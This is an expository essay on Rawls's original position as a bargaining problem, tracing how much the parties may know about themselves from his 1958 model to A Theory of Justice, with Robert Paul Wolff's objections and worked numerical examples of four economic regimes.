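# Rawls's original position as a bargaining game: how much the parties may know about themselves

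## The original position and the two things asked of its parties

The original position is a thought experiment in political philosophy in which a group of people must agree on the basic principles of justice for the society they will live in, without knowing who they will be in it. The American philosopher John Rawls developed the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971).

The parties are the imagined choosers, and the veil of ignorance is the rule that limits what they know. Behind the veil, a party does not know her class, wealth, intelligence, strength, idea of a good life, or psychological quirks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, she also does not know particular facts about her society, such as its history and how rich it is. She does know a lot of general facts, including how markets work, how people develop and behave, and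 what biologists broadly accept. She tries to do as well as she can for herself. She wishes the others neither well nor ill, and she does not mind if they end up with more than she has.

Rawls describes the parties as "theoretically defined individuals", meaning that each has only the knowledge and wants that the theorist specifies. The real people who will live under the principles know their own names and bank balances, and they may be kind or grasping. So a claim about what the parties would choose is a claim about what follows from their description, and a reader who dislikes the conclusion can look for the part of the description that produced it.

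Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that everyone can have at once, including the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience, personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second governs social and economic inequalities. Its first wording permits them only if they work to everyone's advantage and are attached to positions open to all. This leaves the choice of arrangement open, because there are many ways to make everyone better off than they would be under equality. The tighter version requires fair equality of opportunity and adds the difference principle, the rule that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The first principle has strict priority over the second, so in all but extreme circumstances no rise in income can make up for a loss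 of basic liberty.

### Why Rawls wanted a choice

Rawls was arguing against utilitarianism, which holds that a society is just when its institutions produce the greatest total (or, in a later version, the highest average) well-being. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, philosophers had refuted this view many times, but Rawls thought it would keep coming back until somebody offered an equally systematic alternative. He objected that utilitarians treat a society like one person. A person may sensibly accept a bad year for the sake of ten good ones, but when a society makes the same trade, the bad year may fall on one person and the ten good ones on somebody else. If the principles have to come out of an agreement, each person has to accept them separately, and Rawls saw no reason for anyone to accept a lasting loss merely because it raised the total.

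Using an agreement also turns the question of which principles are just into the question of what rational people would agree to in a certain situation. If that situation treats them fairly, whatever they agree to is fair as well. The argument then depends on how the situation is described, and in particular on what the parties know.

John Locke's seventeenth-century social contract shows what can go wrong when the parties know everything about themselves. On Rawls's reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, most of them (all the women, and every man without enough property) would rationally give up their equal political rights to get the benefits of living under a government. The propertied men would end up with the vote. They know their position is strong and can hold out for better terms, which Rawls calls a "threat advantage".

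Rawls himself gives a smaller example about taxes. A man who knows he is rich may find it rational to propose counting welfare taxes as unjust, while a man who knows he is poor will most likely propose the opposite. We learn nothing about justice from either proposal, and neither man would have a reason to make his if he didn't know what he owned.

Nobody ever signed this agreement, but Rawls argues that it still matters because the conditions on the choice are ones we already accept, or could come to accept on reflection, and the thought experiment helps us work out what follows from them. If the resulting principles clash with convictions we hold firmly, for instance that religious intolerance is unjust, we may revise either the convictions or the description of the situation, going back and forth until the two fit. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. The theorist therefore chooses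 how ignorant the parties are, and has to defend that choice. In a list of the elements of the original position, Rawls includes "full information" and "partial knowledge" as alternatives to the veil, and he grants that different descriptions of the situation lead to different principles.

### Bargains, vetoes and definite answers

Rawls calls the principles "the result of a fair agreement or bargain". In game theory, a bargaining problem consists of a set of possible agreements, the payoff each party would get from each agreement, and the payoffs they get if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point. Suppose two people can share ten dollars if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. Their disagreement point is zero each. If a stranger has promised one of them three dollars should the talks fail, the disagreement point is three and zero, and that person has less to lose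 by holding out.

Unanimity means that an agreement counts only if every party accepts it, so each party holds a veto. An outcome is determinate if the situation, as described, selects a single agreement (or a single ranking of the possible agreements) without any further assumption. For example, two people who must order one pot and both prefer tea to coffee will order tea. The ten-dollar split is not determinate, because both people would prefer nine and one, five and five, or one and nine to getting nothing, and choosing among these splits requires an extra rule.

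The original position has entries for all of these. Rawls requires unanimity, and for good: the parties cannot reopen the matter later. His disagreement point is general egoism, roughly everyone doing as he pleases. He hoped that the conditions would pick out a unique set of principles, though he said he would be satisfied if they ranked the main traditional conceptions of justice. He was less committed to the language of games. At one point he remarks that the idea of a game does not really apply, because the parties want a high score for themselves and do not care about beating anyone. (A game theorist would see no obstacle there, since a bargainer in the technical sense also just wants a high payoff.)

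### The two demands

For the thought experiment to work, the parties must meet two demands. They need aims definite enough that they care what they get, and they must lack the facts that would let them favour themselves. The result is then impartial, in that no party has tilted it towards a principle she knows suits her in particular.

The two demands are independent in principle, since a party could know exactly who she is and want nothing, or want a great deal and have no idea who she is. They conflict in practice because people's aims ordinarily come from their particular plans of life. In the blog series *Final Installment of Formal Methods Tutorial*, Robert Paul Wolff (2010), a philosopher who had earlier written a book on Rawls, compares someone who plans to become a professor of philosophy with someone who plans to become a champion surfer. The first cares a lot about access to universities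 and the second hardly at all. A religious hermit might not care about income, or even about civil rights. A party who learns that she has one of these plans gains a reason to care about the outcome, but she also learns which principles to push for. Without that knowledge she is impartial but has much less basis for choosing.

According to Wolff, the parties' purposes must be specific enough to make them care about the agreement, but not so specific that the old conflict between known interests returns.

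A related term is individuation, the degree to which the parties have known traits that distinguish them and give them different reasons. When individuation is high, the parties have something to bargain about, and each can favour herself. Without any individuation, they all reason alike. An older *Original Position* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "the plurality of interested parties disappears", so the problem becomes a choice instead of a negotiation, and that this makes it determinate. Wolff considers the disappearance a defect because Rawls had set out to solve a bargaining game.

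Rawls meets both demands by giving the parties very general aims. He assumes that every rational person wants certain primary goods, whatever else she wants: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. A party knows that she has a plan of life but not which one, and she supposes that more of these goods will serve it better than less. If she turns out to be the hermit, Rawls notes, nobody will force her to take her share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example: a person need not know her purposes in life to know that she will want personal security and an absence of social chaos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that critics soon described plans of life for which one or another of the primary goods is useless. Rawls later defended the list differently, as what free and equal citizens need in order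 to form, revise and pursue their aims.

### Four regimes and three kinds of party

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a society of two people, one more talented than the other, can adopt one of four economic regimes. Basic liberties are the same under all four, so only the distribution is at issue.

| Regime | How it pays | Talented person | Less talented person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal pay for all work | 4 | 4 |
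| B | A modest premium for demanding work | 7 | 5 |
| C | A larger premium | 10 | 4 |
| D | A very large premium, little shared | 15 | 2 |

The step from A to B follows the economic idea behind Rawls's second principle. Higher pay draws talented people into demanding jobs, which raises total output by more than the extra pay and leaves something for everyone else. Wolff calls this remainder an "inequality surplus". He doubts that careers in real economies work anything like this, but it is an assumption of the example. In C the extra pay takes the whole surplus, and in D it also takes part of what the less talented person had under equality.

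The numbers measure how well each person fares on a shared scale, so a 5 for one person is as good as a 5 for the other. This interpersonal comparison is an assumption, and even calling A "equal" depends on it. Rawls makes the same point about one of his own diagrams, where drawing the line of equal distribution between two people presupposes that their gains are comparable. We keep the assumption for the four regimes until there is a reason within a model to question it.

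Suppose first that the parties have no aims. They can see from the table that 7 is larger than 4, but they have no reason to prefer more of something they do not want. So they cannot rank B above A, even though B is higher in both columns. Telling them who they are would not help, since a talented person with no aims has no reason to prefer 15 to 4. After saying that the parties do not know their own ends, Rawls asks whether they are then "reduced to mere guessing", and he introduces their preference for primary goods to answer that they are not.

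If the parties have ordinary aims and each knows who she is, the talented person ranks the regimes D, C, B, A. The less talented person ranks B first, at 5, then A and C, tied at 4, then D. Both prefer B to A, so they can unanimously discard A, but nothing else, because they rank every pair from B, C and D in opposite orders. B, C and D are all efficient in the economist's sense, because no change from any of them makes one person better off without making the other worse off. Rawls says that efficiency gives only a partial ordering and that a further principle has to choose among the efficient points. A distribution in which one person owns everything can be efficient, and so can serfdom, if no serious reform is possible without some loss to the landowners.

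Even the small agreement to drop A depends on the absence of envy, because a less talented person who resented the gap might prefer 4 each to getting 5 while the other gets 7. The agreement does not require comparing the two people, since each needs to compare only her own payoffs.

These two do have something to bargain over, but the table doesn't specify a disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. If failure leaves them with equal pay at A, the less talented person will veto D, because it would take her from 4 down to 2. If failure leaves both with nothing, vetoing D would leave her with nothing instead of 2.

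Finally, suppose the parties keep their aims but don't know their identities. Each party then prefers regime B, which gives her 7 in one place and 5 in the other, to regime A, which gives her 4 in either. The parties all have the same information and aims and reason in the same way, so they all reach the same ranking and nobody needs her veto.

To rank B (7 and 5) against D (15 and 2), a party has to decide how much the chance of 15 is worth against the risk of 2. That means comparing life in the talented person's place with life in the other's, which requires the common scale. A party who looks only at the worst place (the rule called maximin) picks B, and one who looks at the average picks D, with 8.5 against 6. The veil does not settle which of them reasons correctly. Rawls lists knowledge and rationality as separate elements of the original position, and he gives two possible entries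 for rationality. In the one he rejects, the parties use the principle of insufficient reason, which has them treat each place as equally likely when they have no evidence either way.

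## Rawls's 1958 model: parties who know their own talents

Rawls's first version of the choice, in *Justice as Fairness* (1958), has no veil of ignorance. The parties already live and work together under established rules. They know what they want and how well they are doing, and they meet to decide what will count as a fair complaint about those rules.

Rawls is concerned with what he calls practices, which are activities whose rules define offices, moves and penalties. Games, trials, parliaments, markets and systems of property are all practices. On his account, a practice is just if it fits principles that its participants could propose to one another and all accept.

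### How the parties settle complaints

Rawls describes the parties as mutually self-interested, meaning that each normally supports a practice because he expects to gain from it. They need not be selfish within their own families. Rawls suggests picturing the parties as families, and a "person" in the model can also be a nation, a church, a business firm or a team. They are rational in the usual sense, in that they know their own interests, can work out the likely effects of a practice, and stick to a decision once they have made it. Rawls adds to this usual sense of rationality that merely seeing someone else better off does not greatly upset them. Their needs are similar or complementary enough for them to gain from cooperating, and they are equal enough in power and ability that none of them can normally dominate the rest.

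Rawls never lists talents among the things the parties know, but he does nothing to hide them, and people who have worked under the same rules for years will have a fair idea of who is good at what.

From time to time these people discuss whether anyone has a legitimate complaint about a practice. They don't hear any complaint until they are all "roughly of one mind" about the principles for judging complaints. Each person proposes the principles he would like the group to apply to his own complaints, on the understanding that it will apply them to everyone else's too. Once they have acknowledged a principle, it also binds them on future occasions.

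A farmer with a full well, for example, would have every reason to propose that everyone keep his own water if he could drop the rule whenever it stopped suiting him. But if the rule binds him for good, he has to think about the year his well runs dry. Rawls expects a binding commitment to make people wary of principles that favour their present circumstances, because they cannot know the details of their future ones. He compares their caution to that of someone designing a practice in which his enemy will assign him his place.

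In Rawls's 1958 model, the self-interested parties represent people pressing competing claims on one another. Rawls holds that questions of justice arise only among such people, and that an association of saints would hardly have any such disputes. The procedure represents what it is to have a morality, since a person with a morality accepts principles even when they go against him. The model's moral content therefore comes from the rules of the discussion, and the model does not have to take away anything the parties know about themselves.

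### The early principles

The first principle gives everyone who takes part in a practice or is affected by it an equal right to the most extensive liberty compatible with a like liberty for all. Under the second, inequalities are arbitrary unless they attach to positions open to all and we can reasonably expect them to benefit everyone. The difference principle does not appear yet. Rawls claims only that these two principles are typical of a family of principles, not that they are *the* principles of justice.

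Rawls uses "inequalities" to mean differences in benefits and burdens, such as pay, prestige or taxes. Different jobs alone are not an inequality, just as baseball players do not protest that one of them pitches and another catches. He counts an inequality as being to "everyone's advantage" only if a representative person in every position has reason to prefer his prospects with it to his prospects without it. Large gains in one position cannot make up for losses in another. "Open to all" means that people win the better positions in a fair competition on merit. Rawls thinks people shut out of the competition would have a grievance even if they gained from the work of those who got in.

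The parties would reach these two principles by starting from equality, which each might reasonably accept because nobody can secure special terms. They would have no reason to stop there if higher pay for some drew out better work and left everybody with more. Rawls compares giving up the immediate benefits of equality to making an investment. Because no party will sacrifice anything for the others, each insists on a gain for himself, so any inequality they accept must benefit everyone.

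We can apply the second principle by comparing each of the other regimes with equal pay (A, where both people get 4). B passes because it raises the talented person to 7 and the less talented person to 5. D fails because the less talented person drops to 2. C narrowly fails because the less talented person still gets 4, and Rawls stresses that every party must gain. If these two people accepted the principle, they would have to adopt B. But the talented person knows that he would get 3 less under B than under C, and 8 less than under D, so we still need to explain why he would accept the principle.

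### Braithwaite's two musicians

Rawls did not want bargaining strength to settle the matter. He explains why in a footnote on the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 used game theory to work out a fair division of playing time between two musicians. Matthew, who plays the trumpet, would rather they both play at once than neither play, but Luke, who plays the piano, prefers silence to both playing at once.

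This difference gives Matthew a threat advantage. If the talks break down and both men play every evening, Luke suffers more, so Matthew is better placed to hold out. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's, about 60 per cent of the total. If their attitudes to the noise were reversed, Luke would have the threat advantage.

Rawls then changes the instruments, so that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. By the same analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever and as often as he likes. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls writes.

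Rawls does not dispute the mathematics, or game theory as an account of how amoral egoists behave. He objects to starting from a particular case that everyone already knows and taking the preferences and positions of the people in it as given. In his own procedure, Matthew would first have to propose a general rule about noise, and that rule would still bind him if his next neighbour were louder than he is.

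This is also why Rawls denies that his parties bargain. He says they acknowledge standards for judging practices and do not strike any specific agreement. But he allows that one could, "if one liked", regard the principles as the solution of a "highest order" game, in which the players choose the principles for arguing about all later games.

### The "theorem"

In the 1958 article, Rawls says his remarks show only that the two principles could have this sort of background. They are "not offered as a proof" that such people would settle on the principles.

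He made a bolder claim when he republished the essay in 1962, in a collection edited by Peter Laslett and W. G. Runciman. Wolff, in *Part IV Applications*, quotes the key sentence, in which Rawls sets out to establish, as a necessary proposition "intended as a theorem", that mutually self-interested and rational people who follow the procedure "will settle on these two principles". In the same version he concedes that he has not given a rigorous proof, which would take a more elaborate and formal argument.

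The change greatly affects what counts as an objection. A single group that fits the description and does not agree would refute a theorem, but to refute the claim that people *could* acknowledge the two principles, a critic would have to show that no such people ever would. Wolff argues that Rawls needs the theorem because without it Rawls has only expressed his personal preferences about how to organise a society.

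### Wolff's refutation

Wolff first published his refutation in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1966. He complains in a later restatement, *Applications Rawls Second Installment* (2010), that Rawls never explains how the parties play the game, so he has to reconstruct the procedure himself. The players sit in a circle, all within earshot of each other, and one of them proposes a rule. The next player either accepts it or proposes another, and they continue around the circle until a rule has gone all the way round with everyone agreeing to it.

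Wolff takes the players to have cardinal utility functions. Each player's payoffs measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, but their zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We could multiply all of the talented person's payoffs by ten without changing his preferences. So nobody in this game can argue for B on the ground that 7 is closer to 5 than 15 is to 2, because the two people's payoffs are not on a common scale. Each person can still rank the regimes, since that requires only her own scale.

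His first objection is that the game has no stopping rule. Suppose the opening player proposes "everything for myself" and the others refuse. There is a tiny chance that they will one day get tired and give in, and the opening player loses nothing by continuing to play, so he never has a reason to propose anything else.

The 1958 text gives reason to question both parts of this. A player who proposes "everything for myself" has to let the others' complaints be judged by the same principle, and the group cannot give everything to each of several people. Delay may also harm some players, because Rawls says that nobody can bring a complaint until the group has agreed on the principles. Anyone with a serious grievance has to put up with it until then.

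However, this second reply helps Rawls less than it might seem to, because delay hurts some parties more than others. Suppose the two people already live under regime D. While the talks last, the less talented person gets 2 and the talented person gets 15, so she is in a hurry to settle and he is not. If they start from equal pay instead, both lose by not moving to B. The existing practice therefore works like a disagreement point, and whoever it suits can wait, which is the kind of threat advantage that Rawls objected to in Braithwaite.

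A time limit would end the game, but Wolff points out that it gives the advantage to the last player whose turn leaves just enough time for one more trip around the circle. She can propose any rule that is better for everyone than no rule, and the others must accept it or get nothing. In his example, a player with naturally curly hair proposes that people with such hair get first choice of the good jobs.

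Suppose two players are choosing among the four regimes, and both get nothing if time runs out. If the talented person makes the last proposal, he names D, and the less talented person accepts 2 because the alternative is 0. If she makes the last proposal, she names B, and he accepts 7 for the same reason. The outcome therefore depends on who makes the last proposal, which has nothing to do with justice.

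#### Filling the good jobs by lot

Wolff accepts that the parties are roughly equal in power, but his more serious objection is that they still differ in natural ability and all know it. A very talented person will favour a system in which good jobs carry high pay and go to the winners of an open competition, because he expects to win. A less talented person may do better if a lottery fills those jobs from everyone who meets some minimum requirement, such as a college degree with a low grade average. The requirement keeps the work competent enough to produce some surplus, and the lottery gives her a chance she would never have in a competition.

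Suppose the payoffs in Regime B belong to the jobs, so that whoever holds the demanding job gets 7 and whoever holds the ordinary one gets 5. In an open competition, the talented person wins the demanding job and gets 7, while the less talented person gets 5. In a lottery, each has an even chance of 7 or 5, an average of 6. If less able people do the demanding job worse, total output will fall. But as long as the lottery lowers each payoff by less than 1, the less talented person still prefers it and the talented person still prefers the competition.

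Her ranking of the regimes may also change. D comes last for her when the talented person is sure to get the good job. With a lottery and no loss of output, D gives her an even chance of 15 or 2, which averages 8.5, more than a lottery under any other regime.

This objection targets the second clause of the second principle, on which the rest of the theorem depends. Rawls requires a fair competition on merit, but the less talented party has a clear self-interested reason to propose something else. Her proposal is as general as his, and she is neither unreasonable nor envious in making it. Wolff recalls Senator Roman Hruska, who in 1970 defended a Supreme Court nominee by saying that mediocre people were entitled to a little representation too.

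#### "Everyone's advantage" and "most extensive liberty"

Wolff also finds the wording of the second principle incomplete, because "to everyone's advantage" doesn't specify what an unequal practice should be compared with. The likeliest baseline is the same practice with equal pay, though he wonders whether a hospital or a corporation in which everyone earned the same would still be the same institution. Even with that baseline, several unequal schemes may pass the test, with different people doing best under different ones, and the principle gives no way to choose among them.

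This difficulty does not arise for the second principle in our table, but only because B alone passes the test with the numbers we chose. If we add a regime between B and C that pays 9 and 4.5, it passes too, since both people do better under it than under equal pay. He then wants the new regime and she wants B, and the 1958 principle permits either.

If the parties choose directly among the original four regimes, without the principle, they can agree on even less. They still unanimously reject A in favour of B, but B, C and D all remain.

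The first principle has a similar gap. It requires the "most extensive" liberty, as if liberties could be ranked by size. Wolff asks which is the greater liberty, a right to trial by jury without a right to vote, or the reverse. A society could grant both rights, but some liberties conflict. Wolff imagines a society made up only of authors and literary critics. The critics want American libel law, which gives them wide latitude, and the authors want British libel law, which protects the people they consider victims. Extending one group's liberty reduces the other's.

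A reader of Wolff's blog objected that this is the sort of case where people bargain, with each side giving up a little. Wolff granted that it might be a bad example, but replied that if the choice is between the British and American systems as they stand, neither can win unanimous support. The reader's point seems right when there is a range of laws in between, but then the parties need a rule for choosing among them, and "most extensive" does not supply one.

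### How much the uncertain future can do

Rawls's best reply is that Wolff's players think only about the present, whereas a principle in the 1958 model binds everyone in circumstances that nobody can foresee. Near the end of his argument, Rawls describes a commitment made "without knowledge of what will be their peculiar condition", which sounds much like the later veil of ignorance. But these parties are ignorant only of the future, and they can still make predictions from what they know of their present abilities.

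How much this helps depends on how likely people are to change places. Suppose there is some chance that our two people swap positions after choosing a regime, perhaps because an illness or a new technology makes the talented person's skill worthless. Each party then weights each payoff by its probability.

| Regime | Talented person, 10% chance of swapping | Less talented person, 10% chance of swapping | Either person, 50% chance of swapping |
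|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6 |
| C | 9.4 | 4.6 | 7 |
| D | 13.7 | 3.3 | 8.5 |

With a 10 per cent chance of swapping, he still wants D and she still wants B. They agree only when the chance rises above two in seven, or about 29 per cent, and then they both want D. So if the parties go by average payoffs, enough uncertainty about the future leads them to a unanimous choice, but they choose a regime that Rawls's second principle forbids.

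The parties would have to be much more cautious to agree on B. Someone whose enemy will assign him his place should follow maximin and pick B. But Rawls offers the enemy as an illustration, and nothing in his description of rational people requires them to expect the worst. A talented person who sees a 10 per cent risk of losing his position can account for it and still ask for D.

The argument has more force when the worse position is terrible. Rawls gives slavery as an example of a practice that is always unjust, and says that the slaveholder is no more prepared than the slave to acknowledge the principle behind their positions. Suppose that regime D made the less talented person a slave, with a payoff of minus 100. A 10 per cent chance of being that slave would bring the talented person's average down to 3.5, below the 4 he gets from equal pay, so he would reject D out of self-interest.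 A slaveholder who was quite sure of his position would have no such reason to reject D. Only the requirement to propose principles that others could also acknowledge would stop him from proposing it.

That requirement rules out some of Wolff's sillier proposals. A rule about curly hair is hard to defend as a general principle for judging complaints, and "everything for myself" is indefensible. The requirement is much less effective at stopping the talented from proposing principles that favor them. "The best-paid jobs go to the most able, and employers may pay whatever attracts them" is a general principle that names nobody and applies to everyone alike, and a talented person can be fairly confident that it will keep suiting him.

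So Wolff's objection about talent succeeds against the 1962 theorem, even if his circle game leaves out parts of Rawls's procedure. The 1958 claim still holds, since people could acknowledge the two principles, but they could also acknowledge several rival principles.

Wolff recalls that Rawls's face fell when he heard the news at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Wolff then added that Rawls's later essay "Distributive Justice" had met all of his objections by changing the theory so that the parties no longer knew their own talents or places in society. Rawls replied, "Oh, that's all right then."

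## Rawls's 1971 model: parties with nothing to tell them apart

Rawls had already changed his theory when Wolff's refutation appeared in 1966. In the preface to *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says he had by then sent off "Distributive Justice", which was published in 1967. He also thanks the philosopher Allan Gibbard for objecting to the veil of ignorance in an early manuscript of the book. To answer Gibbard, Rawls felt he had to add a theory of what is good for people, which led to the idea of primary goods.

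### What the parties know

A party does not know her talents, class or aims. She also does not know how she feels about risk, which generation she belongs to, or how far her civilisation has advanced. Rawls withholds this much because some questions of justice arise between generations, such as how much capital to save and how much of the natural environment to conserve.

Each party knows that her society is in what Rawls calls the circumstances of justice. Its members have conflicting aims, none of them can dominate the rest, and resources are scarce, though not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. She also knows every general fact that bears on the choice of principles, because she has to predict what a principle would do in practice. It counts against a principle, for example, if people who grew up under it would never come to want to follow it.

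Five formal conditions limit what anyone can propose. A principle has to be general (without proper names or descriptions designed to pick out a particular person), apply to everyone, be publicly known, rank conflicting claims, and be final, with no higher standard to appeal to. "Everyone is to serve Pericles" fails the first condition. "Everyone may pursue his own interests as he pleases" is general, but it doesn't rank any claims, so the parties cannot propose it even though it is their disagreement point.

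These conditions would not have fixed the 1958 model, because the principle "the best-paid jobs go to the most able" satisfies all five. In the 1971 model, a party has no self-interested reason to propose it, since she does not know whether she is able. Wolff's curly-haired player likewise does not know that his hair is curly. Rawls remarks that nobody would make basic rights depend on hair texture, because nobody could tell whether he would gain from it.

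### Why the bargaining stops

Parties with the same information, wants and powers of reasoning will find the same arguments convincing. Rawls concludes that we can view the choice from "the standpoint of one person selected at random". If that person prefers one conception of justice after due reflection, everyone else will too, so the parties can agree unanimously. Rawls also imagines a referee who carries proposals between the parties, forbids coalitions and announces when they have agreed, but he points out that the parties would not need one.

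Rawls concludes that "the parties have no basis for bargaining in the usual sense". The talented person from our four regimes can hold out for D when he knows it will give him 15. Behind the veil he can still refuse to sign anything else, but he can't rule out that D will give him 2. Coalitions have the same problem, because their members can't tell which principles would favour them.

Rawls counts this as a gain because he thinks that without limits on knowledge the bargaining problem would be too complicated for us to solve, even if it had a solution. The parties would agree unanimously only in a few obvious cases, just as our two people, when they knew who they were, could agree only to discard A. Rawls also repeats his objection to Braithwaite and cites the economist Amartya Sen for the view that John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem is ethically defective in much the same way.

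Rawls is frank about what the veil is for: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." His method of reflective equilibrium allows this, since it lets him revise the description of the original position when its results don't fit. It would be cheating if he were offering the original position as an independent proof. But the veil then supports the two principles only for a reader who has some other reason to accept the veil. Rawls's own reason is that an agreement shaped by luck and threats would not be fair.

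The one exception is that the parties know they are contemporaries, and even this little knowledge is enough to bring partiality back. They could agree that nobody has a duty to save for later generations, and keep everything for themselves. Their decision cannot change whether earlier generations saved. None of the parties would object, because the people who would lose have not been born.

Rawls deals with this by changing what the parties want. He has each of them care about some people in the next generation, as the head of a family would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that after critics attacked the assumption about families, he instead had the parties suppose that all earlier generations had followed whatever savings principle they now choose. A party who chooses to save nothing must then suppose that she inherits nothing.

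### How the parties get their motives back

Wolff describes the 1971 model as a series of repairs, most of which create a new problem. The first repair is the veil, which he compares to what we expect of judges. A judge should set her own interests aside and have no agenda before somebody brings her a case. But parties who know nothing about themselves would have no agenda either, except perhaps to decide fairly, and their self-interest would have no content.

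The second repair gives each party a plan of life that will require certain rights, powers and resources, so she now has a reason to care about the outcome. But if the parties knew their plans, Wolff's future professor and future surfer would want different things, and they would bargain again.

Hiding the parties' plans from them ends the disagreement between the professor and the surfer, but it leaves the question they disagreed about unanswered. A party who doesn't know which of the two she is can't tell whether more education and less income would make her better or worse off.

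Rawls's third repair is an index of primary goods, a single number that sums up a bundle of them. Every party wants a higher number, so all the parties rank any two bundles in the same order. Wolff adds that Rawls must assume each further unit is worth having, though worth less than the one before, or he could not use the tools of economics.

Rawls also reworded the second principle, replacing "everyone's advantage" with the difference principle. Under the old wording, both B and the extra regime that gave 9 and 4.5 passed the test, which left our two people to quarrel over them. The difference principle ranks B higher because the worst-off person gets 5 there and only 4.5 in the other regime. Rawls says he takes the standpoint of the worst-off to make the principle determinate. This gives the theorist a reason to adopt the new wording, but a party would still need a reason of her own.

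Wolff (2011), in *The Gospel According to Saint John*, finds it strange that Rawls calls the new wording a better interpretation of the old principle, as if the words were scripture that he could not change. A reader of the blog replied that Rawls was only clearing up an ambiguity in "everyone's advantage". Wolff answered that the old wording had a perfectly straightforward meaning, but that Rawls's bargainers would not have agreed on it. Both may be partly right, since the old principle gave a single answer for the four regimes but not for five.

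### Weighing education against income

So far we have written each person's payoff as one number, which takes the index for granted. Now suppose the less talented person's payoff combines two goods, education and income. The future professor gives education three-quarters of the weight, and the future surfer gives it one-quarter.

| Regime | Education | Income | Index with equal weights | Index with professor's weights | Index with surfer's weights |
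|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose also that the talented person gets equal amounts of both goods, so that his payoffs stay at 4, 7, 10 and 15 whatever the weights. The less talented person then never does better than him, and the difference principle requires making her index as high as possible.

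Equal weights reproduce the payoffs we started with, and the difference principle selects B. It also selects B with the professor's weights. But with the surfer's weights it selects C, and B is no better for her than equal pay. The selection changes from B to C when education's share of the weight falls below three-eighths. So the difference principle gives a determinate answer only after somebody has fixed the weights.

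A party's ignorance does not determine how much weight she should give each good. She might try to average over all the plans she could turn out to have. If half the people in her society are professors and half are surfers, the average gives both goods equal weight and B ranks highest. If more than three-quarters are surfers, C ranks highest. But the veil hides these proportions because they are particular facts about her society.

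She could treat every plan as equally likely, but then she has to decide what counts as one plan. If she counts four kinds of surfing as four separate plans, being a professor becomes only one plan in five, and C wins again.

Wolff calls the problem of constructing such an index "completely insoluble" and compares it to the Consumer Price Index. Statisticians choose a basket of goods in fixed proportions and price the same basket every month. No single basket matches what everybody buys. Cheaper meat doesn't help a vegetarian, and higher housing prices don't affect a family with a thirty-year fixed mortgage. In his 2011 post, Wolff goes further and calls a one-dimensional index of primary goods incoherent.

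"Incoherent" seems too strong, since all three indexes in the table work. The difficulty is choosing one without favoring either the professor or the surfer. People accept a rough price index because it only has to track the cost of living, but Rawls's index would help to decide which of two societies is just.

Rawls's strict priority for the basic liberties makes the problem smaller, because the index does not have to weigh free speech against other goods. Some comparisons need no weights. A ranks above D on any index because it gives the less talented person more of both goods. But other comparisons still require weighing education against income. Rawls wants society to spend on schooling in whatever way most improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured, and he insists that schooling has value beyond its economic benefits because it lets people take part in their culture. That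 is a reason to give education some weight, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be above or below three-eighths.

Rawls later defended his list of primary goods by arguing that the parties want them partly to develop two "moral powers", the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good and the capacity for a sense of justice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This helps decide which goods belong on the list, since a surfer too needs enough education to reconsider her plans and understand the laws she lives under. Beyond that level of education, the surfer and the professor still disagree about how much income another year of school is worth.

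#### Do primary goods favour some ways of living?

The index also raises the question of whether the primary goods are neutral between plans of life. Wolff thinks that Rawls took a side before he listed them, by assuming that every rational person has a long-term plan and wants the means to carry it out. Wolff, citing the sociologist Karl Mannheim, considers this a liberal and humanitarian attitude to time, and only one of several that people have had. Someone who expects God to remake the world soon, for example, will not think much about lifetime earnings.

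Rawls replies that nobody has to take her share, which answers the worry about the hermit's own income. But if the principles lead her society to build workplaces and shops across the valley where she hoped to live in silence, she can't prevent that by giving her money away. Primary goods are useful for a very wide range of plans, so they are a better choice than the goods of any one plan, but they still aren't neutral between plans.

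### Knowing economics without knowing the century

Wolff has another objection, which concerns the parties' knowledge rather than their motives. He argues that nobody could know the general facts about society, as Rawls's parties do, and yet be ignorant of her own place in history.

The veil hides certain facts from the parties but leaves them able to reason, so a party may be able to infer some of what it hides. According to Wolff, people do not have the concepts economists use to state the laws of supply and demand until their society has passed from feudalism to capitalism. A party who knows how supply and demand determine prices in a market economy can therefore infer that her own society has made this change, which the veil was supposed to hide from her.

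This inference is less convincing for Rawls's parties, because the theorist gives them their knowledge of economics. It would be a good inference for a real person, who would have picked up her economics by growing up somewhere. If everyone who enters the room receives the same handbook of social science, whether she comes from a medieval village or a modern city, and she knows this, she can't use its description of markets to work out where she comes from.

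Rawls says that any of us can enter the original position at any time by reasoning within its restrictions, and that it must make no difference who does so or when. But real people who try this can use only the social science they have. A thirteenth-century theologian and a modern economist would rely on different "general facts" about society, and might well choose different principles.

Wolff, who draws on Marx, also doubts that some of these facts are true. He thinks capitalism hides the exploitation that produces profits, so people who live under it mistake its workings for permanent economic laws. If he is right, Rawls has assumed the answer to a question he should have left open. The difficulty arises even if Wolff is wrong about exploitation, because the Stanford Encyclopedia's list of what the parties know includes neoclassical price theory, which economists of other schools dispute.

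The four regimes contain an assumption of this kind. B produces 12 units in total only because we supposed that higher pay draws talented people into demanding jobs. Someone who believed that talented people would do those jobs equally well for equal pay would add a regime that gives 6 units to each place. If she looked only at the worse place, she would prefer this regime to B.

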